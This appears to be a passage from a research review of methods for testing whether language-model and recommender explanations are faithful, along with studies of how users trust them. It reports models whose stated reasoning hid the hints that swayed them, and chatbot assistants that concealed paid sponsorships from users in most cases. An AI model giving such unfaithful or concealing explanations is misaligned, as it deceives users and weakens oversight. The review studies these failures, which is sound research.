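Interest in such tests grew after Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) reported a discouraging result in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added text to questions to nudge language models towards a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the models' answers shifted significantly, but their written reasoning never mentioned the nudge. The reasoning would still have seemed sensible to a reader.

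Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that this kind of test is losing its value because newer models are less easily swayed by such hints. They start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question and explains its answer. For example, it reads a short description of a patient and judges whether the patient has heart disease.
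2. The researchers find another record in the same data that differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.
3. A second model predicts how the first will answer for the new record. It does this once after seeing only the original question and answer, and once after also seeing the explanation.
4. The first model answers for the new record, which shows whether each prediction was right.

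The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. Explanations that allowed perfect prediction would have a gain of 100%, and ones that made prediction worse would have a negative gain.

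Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases covered three medical conditions, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Five models, some of them also among the 18, made the predictions. Every tested model's explanations made these predictions more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%.

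This is the best evidence that a model's own words can usefully explain its decisions, because explanations that only sounded good would not have improved predictions about cases the explainer had not yet seen.

The evidence that models have special knowledge of themselves is weaker. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain for the three strongest models in each family.

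| Family | Own explanations | Another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better than explanations from other models in every model family, which suggests that they contain some information specific to the model being explained. But another model's explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Most models probably connect age and chest pain with heart disease in much the same way, so one model's explanation of such a case will often fit another's decision. Another model's explanations might help less with a recommender trained on a company's own viewing records, because those records were not in the other model's training data.

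Some explanations failed seriously despite the average gain. Between about 5% and 15%, depending on the model, left all five predictors with the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, but anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

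The gain was only 6.0% across the moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Each task also had two possible answers and a short list of features. A recommender chooses among thousands of items, so an explanation would have to convey much more.

### Describing a procedure the model may not have followed

When a model's explanation describes a simple procedure, researchers can carry out that procedure and compare the results. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, did this for group recommendations, such as a film for four friends. They made up 1,500 groups of four people who had each rated 25, 50 or 75 items from 0 to 100. Each of four language models picked ten items for every group and explained how it chose them.

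There are several reasonable ways to combine a group's ratings. Suppose four friends all rate one film 60, and rate another 100, 50, 40 and 30. A rule that adds up the ratings picks the first film, 240 to 220, while a rule that goes by the highest single rating picks the second.

Three of the models, Llama 3.1, Mistral NeMo and Phi-4, produced lists that mostly came closest to the adding rule, but their explanations often mentioned averages. This mismatch, which Waterschoot and colleagues treat as a discrepancy, is harmless because everyone rated every item, so totals and averages give the same ranking.

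Gemma 3 is a better example of a mismatch. With 25 items, its lists were closest to the greatest-pleasure rule, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, but 74% of its explanations gave averaging the ratings as the method. Even this evidence is only suggestive, because the same lists scored 0.91 against the adding rule, and different rules often favour the same items in groups like these.

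Other claims are harder to reconcile with the task. With 75 items, 64% of Mistral's explanations mentioned diversity, but the items had numbers instead of names, and no genres or descriptions. The model could have looked for items with different patterns of ratings, but it more likely wrote what such explanations usually contain. The share of Llama's explanations that mentioned similarity between users or items rose from 26% with 25 items to 75% with 75 items. Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that the models may actually have mixed several criteria. The researchers could test this by changing the ratings to make two users more alike and checking whether the recommended list changed.

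### The factors left out

Pawar and colleagues tried changes of this kind on a task closer to everyday recommendation. They invented 100 clients of a financial firm, each described by 18 features such as age, occupation, financial goals and investible assets. They gave a language model a client's profile and descriptions of 13 advisers, and asked it to recommend one adviser and name, in order, the three features that had most influenced its choice. They instructed it to consider whether changing a feature would change the outcome, and whether that feature alone would determine it.

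Pawar and colleagues measured how necessary a feature was by replacing its value with a very different one, for example by moving a client from the lowest income bracket to the highest. They measured how sufficient it was by keeping that feature and marking the other 17 as unknown. They then compared the results with the model's own list.

Four of the eight models tested were GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort. The average correlation between the model's order of features and the measured order was 0.349 for necessity and 0.354 for sufficiency, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Swapping two neighbouring features in a list of three without ties gives a correlation of 0.5, so the average agreement was worse than a single such swap would produce. Agreement was better in a second task, rating the risk of prompts.

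Many lists also left out a feature stronger than one they included. In 57.6% of responses, at least one unlisted feature was more necessary than the weakest listed one, and in 58.1% at least one was more sufficient. On average, changing the most necessary unlisted feature altered the recommendation 70% of the time, compared with 48% for the feature the model had listed third.

The comparison is somewhat harsh. It sets the strongest of 15 unnamed features against the weakest of three named ones, and each score comes from only three runs, so an unnamed feature will sometimes score higher by chance. On average, the three named features were slightly more necessary than the three strongest unnamed ones (0.584 against 0.561). The models were far from choosing at random, but they often left out features with similar influence.

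More reasoning helped with one part of the problem. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4.

| Reasoning effort | Responses omitting a more sufficient feature | Correlation with necessity | Correlation with sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Low | 60% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Medium | 48% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| High | 40% | 0.35 | 0.50 |

As effort increased, omissions by the sufficiency measure fell steadily, but the order of the named features stopped improving after low or medium effort. Choosing the right features and ranking them seem to be separate skills. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted stronger features less often than Claude Sonnet 5, but Sonnet put the features it named in a better order.

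### How an explanation can inform and still omit

These omissions are compatible with the gains Mayne and colleagues found. Their test credits an explanation for any information that improves on having no explanation, whereas Pawar and colleagues ask whether the explanation identifies the strongest influences.

Suppose a model chooses an adviser based on a client's goals, assets, age and occupation, but its explanation names only the first three. An observer who reads it will expect a change of age to affect the choice, and will often be right, but won't anticipate the cases where a change of occupation affects it. The explanation improves the observer's predictions overall but leaves out one of the causes.

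Omissions matter more to a client reading one explanation than to a firm reading many. Pawar and colleagues found that the features named most often across all clients were also the most influential overall, with a correlation of 0.90 for necessity and 0.81 for sufficiency. A firm that collected a hundred explanations could get a good idea of what its model generally relies on. A client can't tell whether her one explanation is among the 58% that left out something stronger. If the firm had recorded her occupation wrongly and this had decided the match, an explanation that named her goals, assets and age would give her no reason to check what the firm had recorded as her occupation.

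## Do the tests of faithfulness measure the same thing?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations improve an observer's predictions, while Pawar and colleagues tested whether explanations name the strongest causes. The tests differ even more across the wider literature, where researchers use "faithful" for at least four properties. Only two of these properties concern the inputs that drove the output.

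### Four properties with one name

Some researchers mean that the explanation agrees with data about the item. Mehta (2026), in *HELM*, defines faithfulness as accurately reflecting the rationale for a recommendation without inventing anything. But the automatic measure is:

Faithfulness = verified claims / total claims

A program extracts each attribute that the explanation claims the item has and looks it up in a database. This test doesn't use the recommender, so it measures factuality.

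Twelve experts also rated faithfulness from 1 to 5, and their ratings did not follow the automatic scores. Explanations from fixed templates were 97.1% accurate and got an average rating of 3.78, while GPT-4's explanations were 81.7% accurate and got 4.02. Mehta attributes the templates' lower ratings to their generic, impersonal content, which does not affect whether they gave the right cause.

Others call an explanation faithful when its tone fits the predicted rating, which is the criterion Sani and colleagues list. The two remaining meanings are that the explanation names the same inputs as another analysis of the recommender, and that changing the cited input changes the output.

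Ana's three explanations show how much the tests' results can differ. For the test that compares an explanation with another analysis, suppose the tester uses SHAP to divide the score of *The Bourne Identity* among her films, and accepts an explanation if the film it cites is among the top three.

| Explanation | True of the film? | Positive tone? | Cites one of SHAP's top three? | Does deleting the cited film change the recommendation? |
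|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Because you watched *Casino Royale*" | Nothing to check | No, neutral | Yes | Yes |
| "Because you like spy thrillers" | Yes | Yes | No film cited | No film cited |
| "Because it is set in Paris, like *Amélie*" | Yes | No, neutral | Yes | No |

Only the *Casino Royale* explanation is faithful, but it does not pass the tests based on item data or tone. The spy explanation passes both, even though the system has no data on genres. The Paris explanation passes the SHAP test because *Amélie* made the third-largest contribution to the score, but it would fail if the tester accepted only the top two films.

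Even the deletion test depends on how the tester reads the explanation. A tester could take "spy thrillers" to mean *Casino Royale* and *Mission: Impossible* and delete both. *The Bourne Identity* would then score 0.20 and *Midnight in Paris* 0.60, so the spy explanation would pass. The test would have shown that the two deleted films mattered, but not that the system chose by genre.

### Keeping plausibility out of the test

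Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers should define and test faithfulness separately from plausibility. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that someone will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation describes the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge would act on it.

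They conclude that people should not grade faithfulness by judging the quality of explanations, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do this would not need an explanation. Tests should not rely on correct answers provided by people either, because an explanation must also account for the model's mistakes. By these standards, HELM's expert ratings measure plausibility. Comparing an explanation with a customer's review, as Sani and colleagues also do, has the same weakness.

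Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a useful explanation is not necessarily faithful. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn which answers to trust and make better decisions, but the highlighted words played no part in producing the answers. A film service could do the same by writing lively reasons for its safest recommendations and dull ones for the rest.

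Jacovi and Goldberg also identify three assumptions behind existing tests, without endorsing them:

| Assumption | Test that relies on it |
|---|---|
| Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way | Check whether the explainer can imitate the model's decisions |
| A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar | Check whether similar cases get similar explanations |
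| Some inputs matter more than others, and each contributes independently | Erase the inputs an explanation ranks highest and see whether the decision changes |

Ana's case gives reasons to doubt two of these assumptions. A recommender that went by genre could produce the same list as one that went by audiences, so identical predictions don't prove that two systems reason the same way. Inputs also don't always act independently. If Ana had watched a second Bond film, the effect of deleting *Casino Royale* would depend on whether that film had been deleted too.

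The assumption about similar cases can mislead too. Zhang, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *RobustExplain*, altered invented shopping histories, for example by adding accidental clicks, and measured how much four language models' explanations of a recommendation changed. The average similarity was 0.51 on a scale where 1 means no change. They rightly present this as a measure of robustness. A faithful explanation should change if the alteration removed the purchase behind the recommendation, and a system that gave everyone the same sentence would get a perfect score.

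### Comparing two lists of important inputs

To check whether an explanation names the right inputs, a tester needs to know which inputs those are. In *A Reusable Model-agnostic Framework for Faithfully Explainable Recommendation and System Scrutability*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) therefore tested explainers on recommenders whose evidence is already partly visible. One was the explicit factor model, which scores products partly by features such as battery life. Another, A2CF, uses neural networks to estimate how much each customer cares about each feature and how well each product does on it, and to compute the final score.

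The explainer was a separate, simpler model trained to imitate the recommender's scores without access to its workings. For each of a customer's top 20 recommendations, Xu and colleagues measured the overlap between the five features most important to the recommender and the five most important to the explainer. The published figures appear to be the share of the five features that matched, since random choices among the 200 features of electronic goods scored 0.024, close to the 5/200 (0.025) expected by chance.

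They also ran a deletion test, though they treated it as a measure of whether people could correct the system. They took products near the top of the list that the customer had not chosen, blanked out the feature that the explainer ranked first, and counted how many places each product fell. The table gives the results for A2CF on electronic goods for two versions of the explainer, HAM, which may use only features that the customer and the product have in common, and SAM, which may use any feature.

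| Explainer | Overlap with the recommender's top five | Average fall in rank | Correlation with the recommender's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM | 0.369 | 1,411 places | 0.29 |
| SAM | 0.153 | 46 places | 0.95 |
| CountER | 0.112 | 397 places | Doesn't rank |
| PRINCE | 0.085 | 296 places | Doesn't rank |

SAM reproduced the recommender's ranking almost perfectly, but on average fewer than one of its five features matched the recommender's. HAM reproduced the ranking poorly, but nearly two of its features matched. This is good evidence against assuming that two models that make the same predictions must make them for the same reasons. It also gives more reason to doubt the explanations of a language model trained to imitate a recommender.

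The overlap and deletion tests also gave conflicting results. SAM did better than CountER on overlap, but the features CountER chose had a much larger effect when Xu and colleagues blanked them out. Part of the difference may come from comparing five features in one test and one feature in the other.

Xu and colleagues conclude from the low overlap between PRINCE and CountER that a true counterfactual explanation need not reflect the recommender's reasoning. The overlap could also be low because the two methods correctly describe different things. In Tan and colleagues' example, a phone's screen contributed most to its score, but its battery kept it ahead of the other phones. A list of the largest contributions would start with the screen, while CountER would name the battery, and both would be correct.

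The recommender's own list of features is an imperfect standard for judging explanations. The explicit factor model adds a predicted rating that depends on factors nobody can name, so its top five features may have had little effect on a product's rank. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their test works only with interpretable recommenders that use the same inputs as the explainer. It can't be applied directly to opaque systems, where a separate explainer would be most useful.

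Overlap scores also need a baseline. For recommenders that follow paths through a knowledge graph, Xu and colleagues scored each explainer's path by how few steps they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn it into the recommender's path, with 1 meaning identical. Random paths scored between 0.41 and 0.60, and the best explainers scored only 0.04 to 0.08 higher. All paths between a given customer and product have the same start and end, which probably raises the score of even an irrelevant path.

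### Deleting what the explanation cites

Deletion tests avoid the need for an answer key, because the tester can observe how the recommender itself responds. Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, use several versions, including these:

Deletion score = item's score without the cited films / original score (lower is better)

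Insertion score = item's score with only the cited films / original score (higher is better)

Rank test = whether the item stays in the top *K* without the cited films (leaving is better)

These are graded versions of necessity and sufficiency, but measuring the change in score can lead to a different conclusion from measuring the change in rank. Deleting *Casino Royale* leaves *The Bourne Identity* with 50% of its score, and deleting *Amélie* leaves it with 85%, so the Paris explanation gets some credit on the deletion score. It gets none by rank, because deleting *Amélie* widens *The Bourne Identity*'s lead.

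Barkan and colleagues' own method, SPINRec, compares the user's history with several other people's, calculates an explanation from each comparison, and keeps the one that does best on a chosen test of this kind. This selection makes sense if the test measures what the user needs to know. SPINRec beat every rival on such tests, but some of its advantage comes from selecting explanations on a test closely related to the final one. The result is therefore weaker evidence that SPINRec captures the recommender's reasoning in general.

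### Masking features in grocery recommendations

In *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*, Cao, Dombe and colleagues (2026) used a related test at Walmart. Their task was to predict which previously bought groceries would be in a customer's next order. They described each customer-product pair by 28 features, such as how often the customer bought the product, how many days had passed since the last purchase, and how many people reorder it.

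A language model read the 28 values and gave a score for how likely the customer was to buy the product again. It also had to name exactly three features as its strongest evidence and write a short explanation. Cao and colleagues then tested whether those features mattered to two conventional rankers, an XGBoost model and a neural network:

1. For each customer and product, they replaced the three cited features with the median values from the training data.
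2. The ranker scored the products again.
3. They compared the new ranking with the old one, using the customer's actual next order as the standard.

Masking gap = ranking quality before − ranking quality after

A larger gap means the cited features did more to help the ranker predict purchases. For comparison, Cao and colleagues masked three features chosen at random, the three with the largest SHAP values for XGBoost, or the three that mattered most to the neural network according to integrated gradients. Integrated gradients is a method that adds up the effects of small changes in each input.

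The table shows gaps in NDCG@5, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when products the customer later bought are near the top of the first five. Before masking, the rankers scored between 0.65 and 0.73. Each cell lists the gap for XGBoost first, then the gap for the neural network.

| Source of the three features | Instacart | Carbo-Loading | Walmart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.007 / −0.006 | 0.007 / 0.001 | 0.019 / 0.026 |
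| SHAP on XGBoost | 0.039 / 0.038 | 0.084 / 0.156 | 0.126 / 0.084 |
| Integrated gradients on the neural network | 0.036 / 0.033 | 0.112 / 0.152 | 0.147 / 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.012 / −0.010 | −0.015 / 0.038 | 0.074 / 0.013 |
| GPT-4o | 0.046 / 0.025 | −0.032 / 0.018 | 0.059 / 0.024 |
| GPT-4o, revised prompt | 0.023 / 0.014 | 0.012 / 0.013 | 0.102 / 0.081 |

The features the language models chose were sometimes informative. On Instacart, masking the features GPT-4o chose hurt XGBoost slightly more than masking those chosen by SHAP. But on Walmart's data, GPT-4o's choices mattered no more to the neural network than random features. The revised prompt also gave percentiles, which show whether a value is high or low compared with the customer's other products. This made the choices much better on Walmart's data, but not consistently on the other two datasets.

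Choosing good evidence and ranking well were separate abilities. On Walmart's data, the revised prompt increased the masking gap on all 18 measures that Cao and colleagues calculated, but GPT-4o's own ranking quality fell from 0.624 to 0.560. With only 100 customers in each dataset, small differences in these figures could be due to chance.

Cao and colleagues also checked whether the wording matched the cited features, using 3,599 Instacart explanations. When an explanation mentioned a kind of evidence, such as how recently the customer had bought the product, the model had cited a feature of that kind 95% of the time. The numbers in the text were almost always right, but the text covered only 74% of the kinds of evidence the model had cited. The model had more trouble choosing features that mattered than describing the ones it chose.

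### Relevance to purchases and relevance to the model

Cao and colleagues say that their test measures the features' relevance to future purchases. It does not show that the features cause purchases or reveal the language model's reasoning, or that an explanation is completely faithful. These limits matter because the language model was not given the rankers' scores. The features it named are at best its reasons for its own score, while the test measures their effect on two other models.

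The results for the comparison methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, support this caution. They suggest that the test mainly finds features that would help any good model. If the gap measured faithfulness to a particular ranker, features from analysing that ranker should usually produce the larger gap. In four of the six comparisons between the two methods, features from analysing the other ranker produced the larger gap, though some of the differences are tiny.

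The test can penalise a faithful explanation. Suppose XGBoost puts oat milk first because of the aisle number, which doesn't help predict what this customer will buy. Masking the aisle number would improve the ranking, so an explanation that correctly identified it as the reason would get a negative score. GPT-4o's score of −0.032 on the Carbo-Loading data could be such a case, or it could be chance. Because of this problem, Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations of wrong predictions to count as much as explanations of right ones. Measuring how far masking moves oat milk in XGBoost's list, regardless of what the customer bought, would come closer to testing faithfulness.

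### What goes in place of a deleted input

Masking replaces a feature's original value with another, and the choice of replacement can decide the result. Suppose a ranker relies entirely on the number of days since the last purchase. If a customer last bought coffee 12 days ago and the median is also 12, replacing the value with the median changes nothing, so the feature would score zero on the test even though it is the only one the ranker used.

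Replacing a value with the median can also create impossible customers. If someone bought coffee five times in the past month and the median lifetime total is three, masking their total produces a customer who bought coffee more often in the past month than in their whole life. No such case appeared in the ranker's training data, so its output may be erratic. Cao and colleagues mention that medians are particularly unnatural for categorical or yes-or-no features.

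Barkan and colleagues make a similar objection to comparing each user with someone who has watched nothing. Real users have histories, and recommenders also learn from what people have not watched. The objection applies more to tests of sufficiency, such as keeping only one film, than to tests of necessity, such as deleting one film from a long history. A recommender trained on long histories may treat a history of one film strangely. A long history with one film deleted looks like the histories of many real users, and Ana could delete the film herself.

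Redundant inputs cause a different error. Cao and colleagues' features include purchases in the past 30, 60 and 90 days, so a ranker that loses one can get much of the same information from the others. Xu and colleagues found the same problem in music recommendations. Hundreds of paths could connect a listener to an artist's work, and removing one often left the recommendation in first place, even though that path might have contributed as much as any other. A tester could remove related inputs together to find out whether they matter as a group.

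No single replacement is correct, so a tester can try several. They could replace deleted purchases with those of similar customers, and fill in a masked number with values from several real customers instead of one median. If the result is the same each time, the choice of replacement is unlikely to have caused it. If the result changes, the test shows only that the feature mattered in comparison with some alternatives and not others.

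### Building systems with known causes

No test can settle which of the others is right, because for real systems there is no known correct explanation to check against. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), a study of the reasoning that language models write out, makes this point about its own measures, which it treats as proxies, and recommends using several. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two measures of faithfulness to pick the best explanations to include in prompts. The measures often disagreed substantially, so the choice of measure affected both which explanations were picked and how much they helped.

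Researchers could make progress by building recommenders for which they know what causes each recommendation. In a recommender like Ana's, anyone can work out from the similarities which films are necessary or sufficient for a recommendation. Oshchepkov and Tommasel used a recommender based on popularity, and their results have already exposed a bad test, in which a language model acting as judge gave its lowest marks for transparency to the template that stated the true cause.

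Engineers could also add a known cause to a more realistic system. Suppose they add 0.20 to the score of every film from one studio, then collect the films that would not have ranked first without it. A faithful explanation of why those films ranked first must mention the studio. A method that credits only the viewer's love of thrillers has failed, and so has any test that scores that method highly.

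Success on such systems would not guarantee success on a large neural network, where many weak causes may interact. Even with complete knowledge of the mechanism, one must still choose whether to explain an item's score or its rank.

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since an explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong somewhere. They want measures of how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, so that people can decide whether it is good enough for their purpose. Tran and colleagues came close to this when they retrained two recommenders and reported how often ACCENT's predicted replacement came first. Readers can tell from those figures what change the researchers made, what outcome they counted, and how often the explanation would have been wrong.

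## Can users tell a true explanation from an invented one?

Deleting a film and rerunning the recommender can show whether an explanation was faithful, but usually only the company that owns the system can do this. Asking users would be easier. If they notice false reasons and mark them down, a company that keeps its best-rated explanations will tend to keep the true ones. Otherwise, the same policy could favor invented explanations.

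A user can easily spot some errors. Ana would know that "because you watched *Titanic*" was wrong if she had never seen it. But she couldn't tell from her own experience that *Amélie* had counted against *The Bourne Identity*.

### Invented reasons that people rated highest

Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, compared explanations that reported a recommender's actual evidence with explanations that could not have reported it. They used PGPR, a recommender that follows paths, so they had a record of how it reached each film. One path led from a user through *Interstellar* and the genre "drama film" to *Dark Water*.

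The language model gpt-oss-120b explained 989 recommendations to 100 users, using 18 prompts that varied in four respects: the user's expertise, the films the user had watched, the path and how the recommender worked, and whether the goal was to make the system more transparent. When a prompt contained nothing about the user's tastes, the model made up a viewing history or a favourite genre, as did two other models.

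Wardatzky and colleagues could not feasibly test every prompt on people, so they chose five prompts and 20 explanations from each. Each of the 216 participants read eight explanations from a single prompt and rated them from 1 to 5 on six statements, such as "The explanation helps me understand why I saw this recommendation." Fourteen language models rated explanations on the same statements.

| What the prompt contained | People's average | Language models' average |
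|---|---|---|
| Lay reader, transparency goal | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Lay reader, transparency goal, films watched | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Lay reader, films watched | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Films watched | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The path only | 3.12 | 2.61 |

The highest-rated explanations came from a prompt that included neither the user's history nor the path, so any claims in them about the user's tastes or the recommender were guesses. Three prompts listed films the user had watched, but the model still had to guess how those films had led to the recommendation. Explanations that reported the actual path were rated lowest.

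Participants did not seem to notice anything missing. Four of the five groups read explanations written without the path, yet of the six statements, participants agreed most strongly (3.78 on average) that the explanation would help them identify wrong recommendations.

### Short texts and other people's films

The path explanations may have been rated poorly because they were short, so these results don't show that people prefer falsehoods or that being true makes an explanation less appealing. They were the shortest from any of the 18 prompts, averaging about 28 words in a single sentence. Longer explanations got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.46, and a longer text has more room to make the film sound attractive. But the correlation doesn't prove that length was responsible, because it partly reflects the path explanations themselves, which were both short and poorly rated.

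The path may also be a weak reason to watch a film. "You watched *Interstellar*, which is a drama, and so is *Dark Water*" accurately reports PGPR's search, but thousands of films are dramas. Like any PGPR path, this one doesn't explain the film's rank.

Participants were also rating recommendations made for someone else. If an explanation mentioned that person's love of a film she had never seen, she would notice the mistake, but the participants had no way to. Wardatzky and colleagues accept that people might spot false statements more easily in explanations of their own recommendations.

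Six of the 18 prompts would have allowed a fairer comparison. They combined the path with the user's history and a description of the recommender, and probably produced longer explanations. Wardatzky and colleagues did not show these explanations to people, but the language models rated them only 0.25 points higher on average than the path-only explanations. The gap between the path-only explanations and the others in the table is much larger, at about 0.9 points. If people reacted in the same way as the models, length would account for only part of the result.

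### Language models as judges

A company could test many more explanations if language models could rate them in place of people. Wardatzky and colleagues measured agreement on ratings with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They treat 0.67 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

| Comparison | Agreement on ratings (alpha) | Agreement on order (rank correlation) |
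|---|---|---|
| Between language models | At most 0.30 for any prompt and statement | 0.66 on average |
| Between people who saw the same prompt | 0.04 to 0.11 | 0.08 to 0.24 |
| Between people and the closest model, Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.45 | 0.41 |

The models' choices of the best explanations agreed more closely than their scores did. People barely agreed with each other on either. Larger models came closer to the human ratings than smaller ones. Wardatzky and colleagues recommend using models with at least 120 billion parameters to decide which explanations are worth testing on people.

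This is a sensible way to predict which explanations people will like, but not which are faithful, because a model that imitated people perfectly would also rate the invented reasons higher. Like the grader in Oshchepkov and Tommasel's study, the judges had no information about how the recommender had chosen the film. The explanation also affected how they rated the film itself. DeepSeek's average rating for the quality of the recommendations ranged from 1.33 to 3.11 depending on the prompt, although the films were the same.

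In Mehta's study, experts preferred GPT-4's explanations to more accurate ones built from templates. Mehta argues that companies should have to verify explanations before users see them. Mehta's check looks up claims about the item in a database, so it would catch a false claim about the item's setting but miss a false claim about why the system recommended it.

### Judging answers that may be wrong

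Researchers have also tested whether explanations help people notice that an AI system's answer is wrong. These experiments show how critically people read explanations, although noticing a wrong answer is different from noticing a false explanation.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from a language model, DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

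The study had five groups of 25 participants. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the text DeepSeek R1 produced before answering, and a third saw a summary of it. The other two groups read explanations that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards. One of these groups read arguments that the answer was right, and the other read arguments on both sides, which Palod and colleagues call a dual explanation.

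| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, one-sided arguments slightly increased people's acceptance of wrong answers and increased their acceptance of right answers much more. Reasoning traces increased acceptance of right answers but not of wrong ones. These results support a milder conclusion than the one Palod and colleagues draw, which is that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them.

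Dual explanations did the most to stop people accepting wrong answers, and they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as reasoning traces did. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could be due to chance. Dual explanations are still worth trying in recommenders, which could give a reason to skip a film alongside the reason to watch it.

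Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 57% of the reasoning traces, even though the traces were more closely connected to that process. DeepSeek R1 generated each trace on the way to its answer, though a trace may still not be faithful. DeepSeek V3 wrote the arguments after R1 had answered, so they could describe R1's process only by coincidence.

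Palod and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Sharma and colleagues that tested unfaithful explanations directly. People who saw one response at a time trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as responses with genuine ones.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether the style of an explanation matters. Their 320 participants each judged 20 real cases, predicting either whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. All saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 67% to 76% of the time, and some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The three kinds of explanation were similar in length.

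None of the explanations significantly changed how often people were right. But people followed GPT-4o's prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase for persuasive explanations fell just short of significance, and it was even smaller for extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

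Participants found out after every case whether they had been right, but they still did not learn when to ignore an explanation. Someone choosing films gets slower and vaguer feedback, since disliking a film doesn't show whether the stated reason for recommending it was false.

Experience with AI may help. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), among people who read text explanations, those without AI experience switched to the AI's suggestion 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Those with experience switched 51.1% of the time when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. The experienced group was better at telling good suggestions from bad, but also rejected almost half of the good ones.

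### Reasons that hide a sponsor

Companies may have a motive to leave out the real cause of a recommendation, for example when an advertiser has paid for it. Researchers can study this case well because they can choose which products are sponsored.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested language models as flight-booking assistants instructed to favour sponsoring airlines. In one experiment, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. The models often mentioned a sponsored flight anyway, and when they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average (89% for GPT-5.1 and 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus). Wu and colleagues found no false statements about features such as price, duration or stopovers, but the explanations left out why the assistant had mentioned the flight.

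Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment with 12 models and found that the models concealed the sponsorship about 70% of the time. The researchers' first attempt had produced a figure of 3%, because the language model that judged the replies had also read the models' hidden reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as telling the user.

Asking for a neutral comparison table first can protect users who can't tell that an explanation is invented. In a test with two flights, ten open models recommended the sponsored one, which cost about twice as much, 46.9% of the time. When the user first asked for a table, the rate fell to 1.0%. A table puts the prices side by side, so the user depends less on the assistant's reasons.

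In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured the effect on people's choices. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, which they expected to receive. A random fifth of the books each person saw counted as sponsored. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had promoted. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias.

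| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that put sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that put sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

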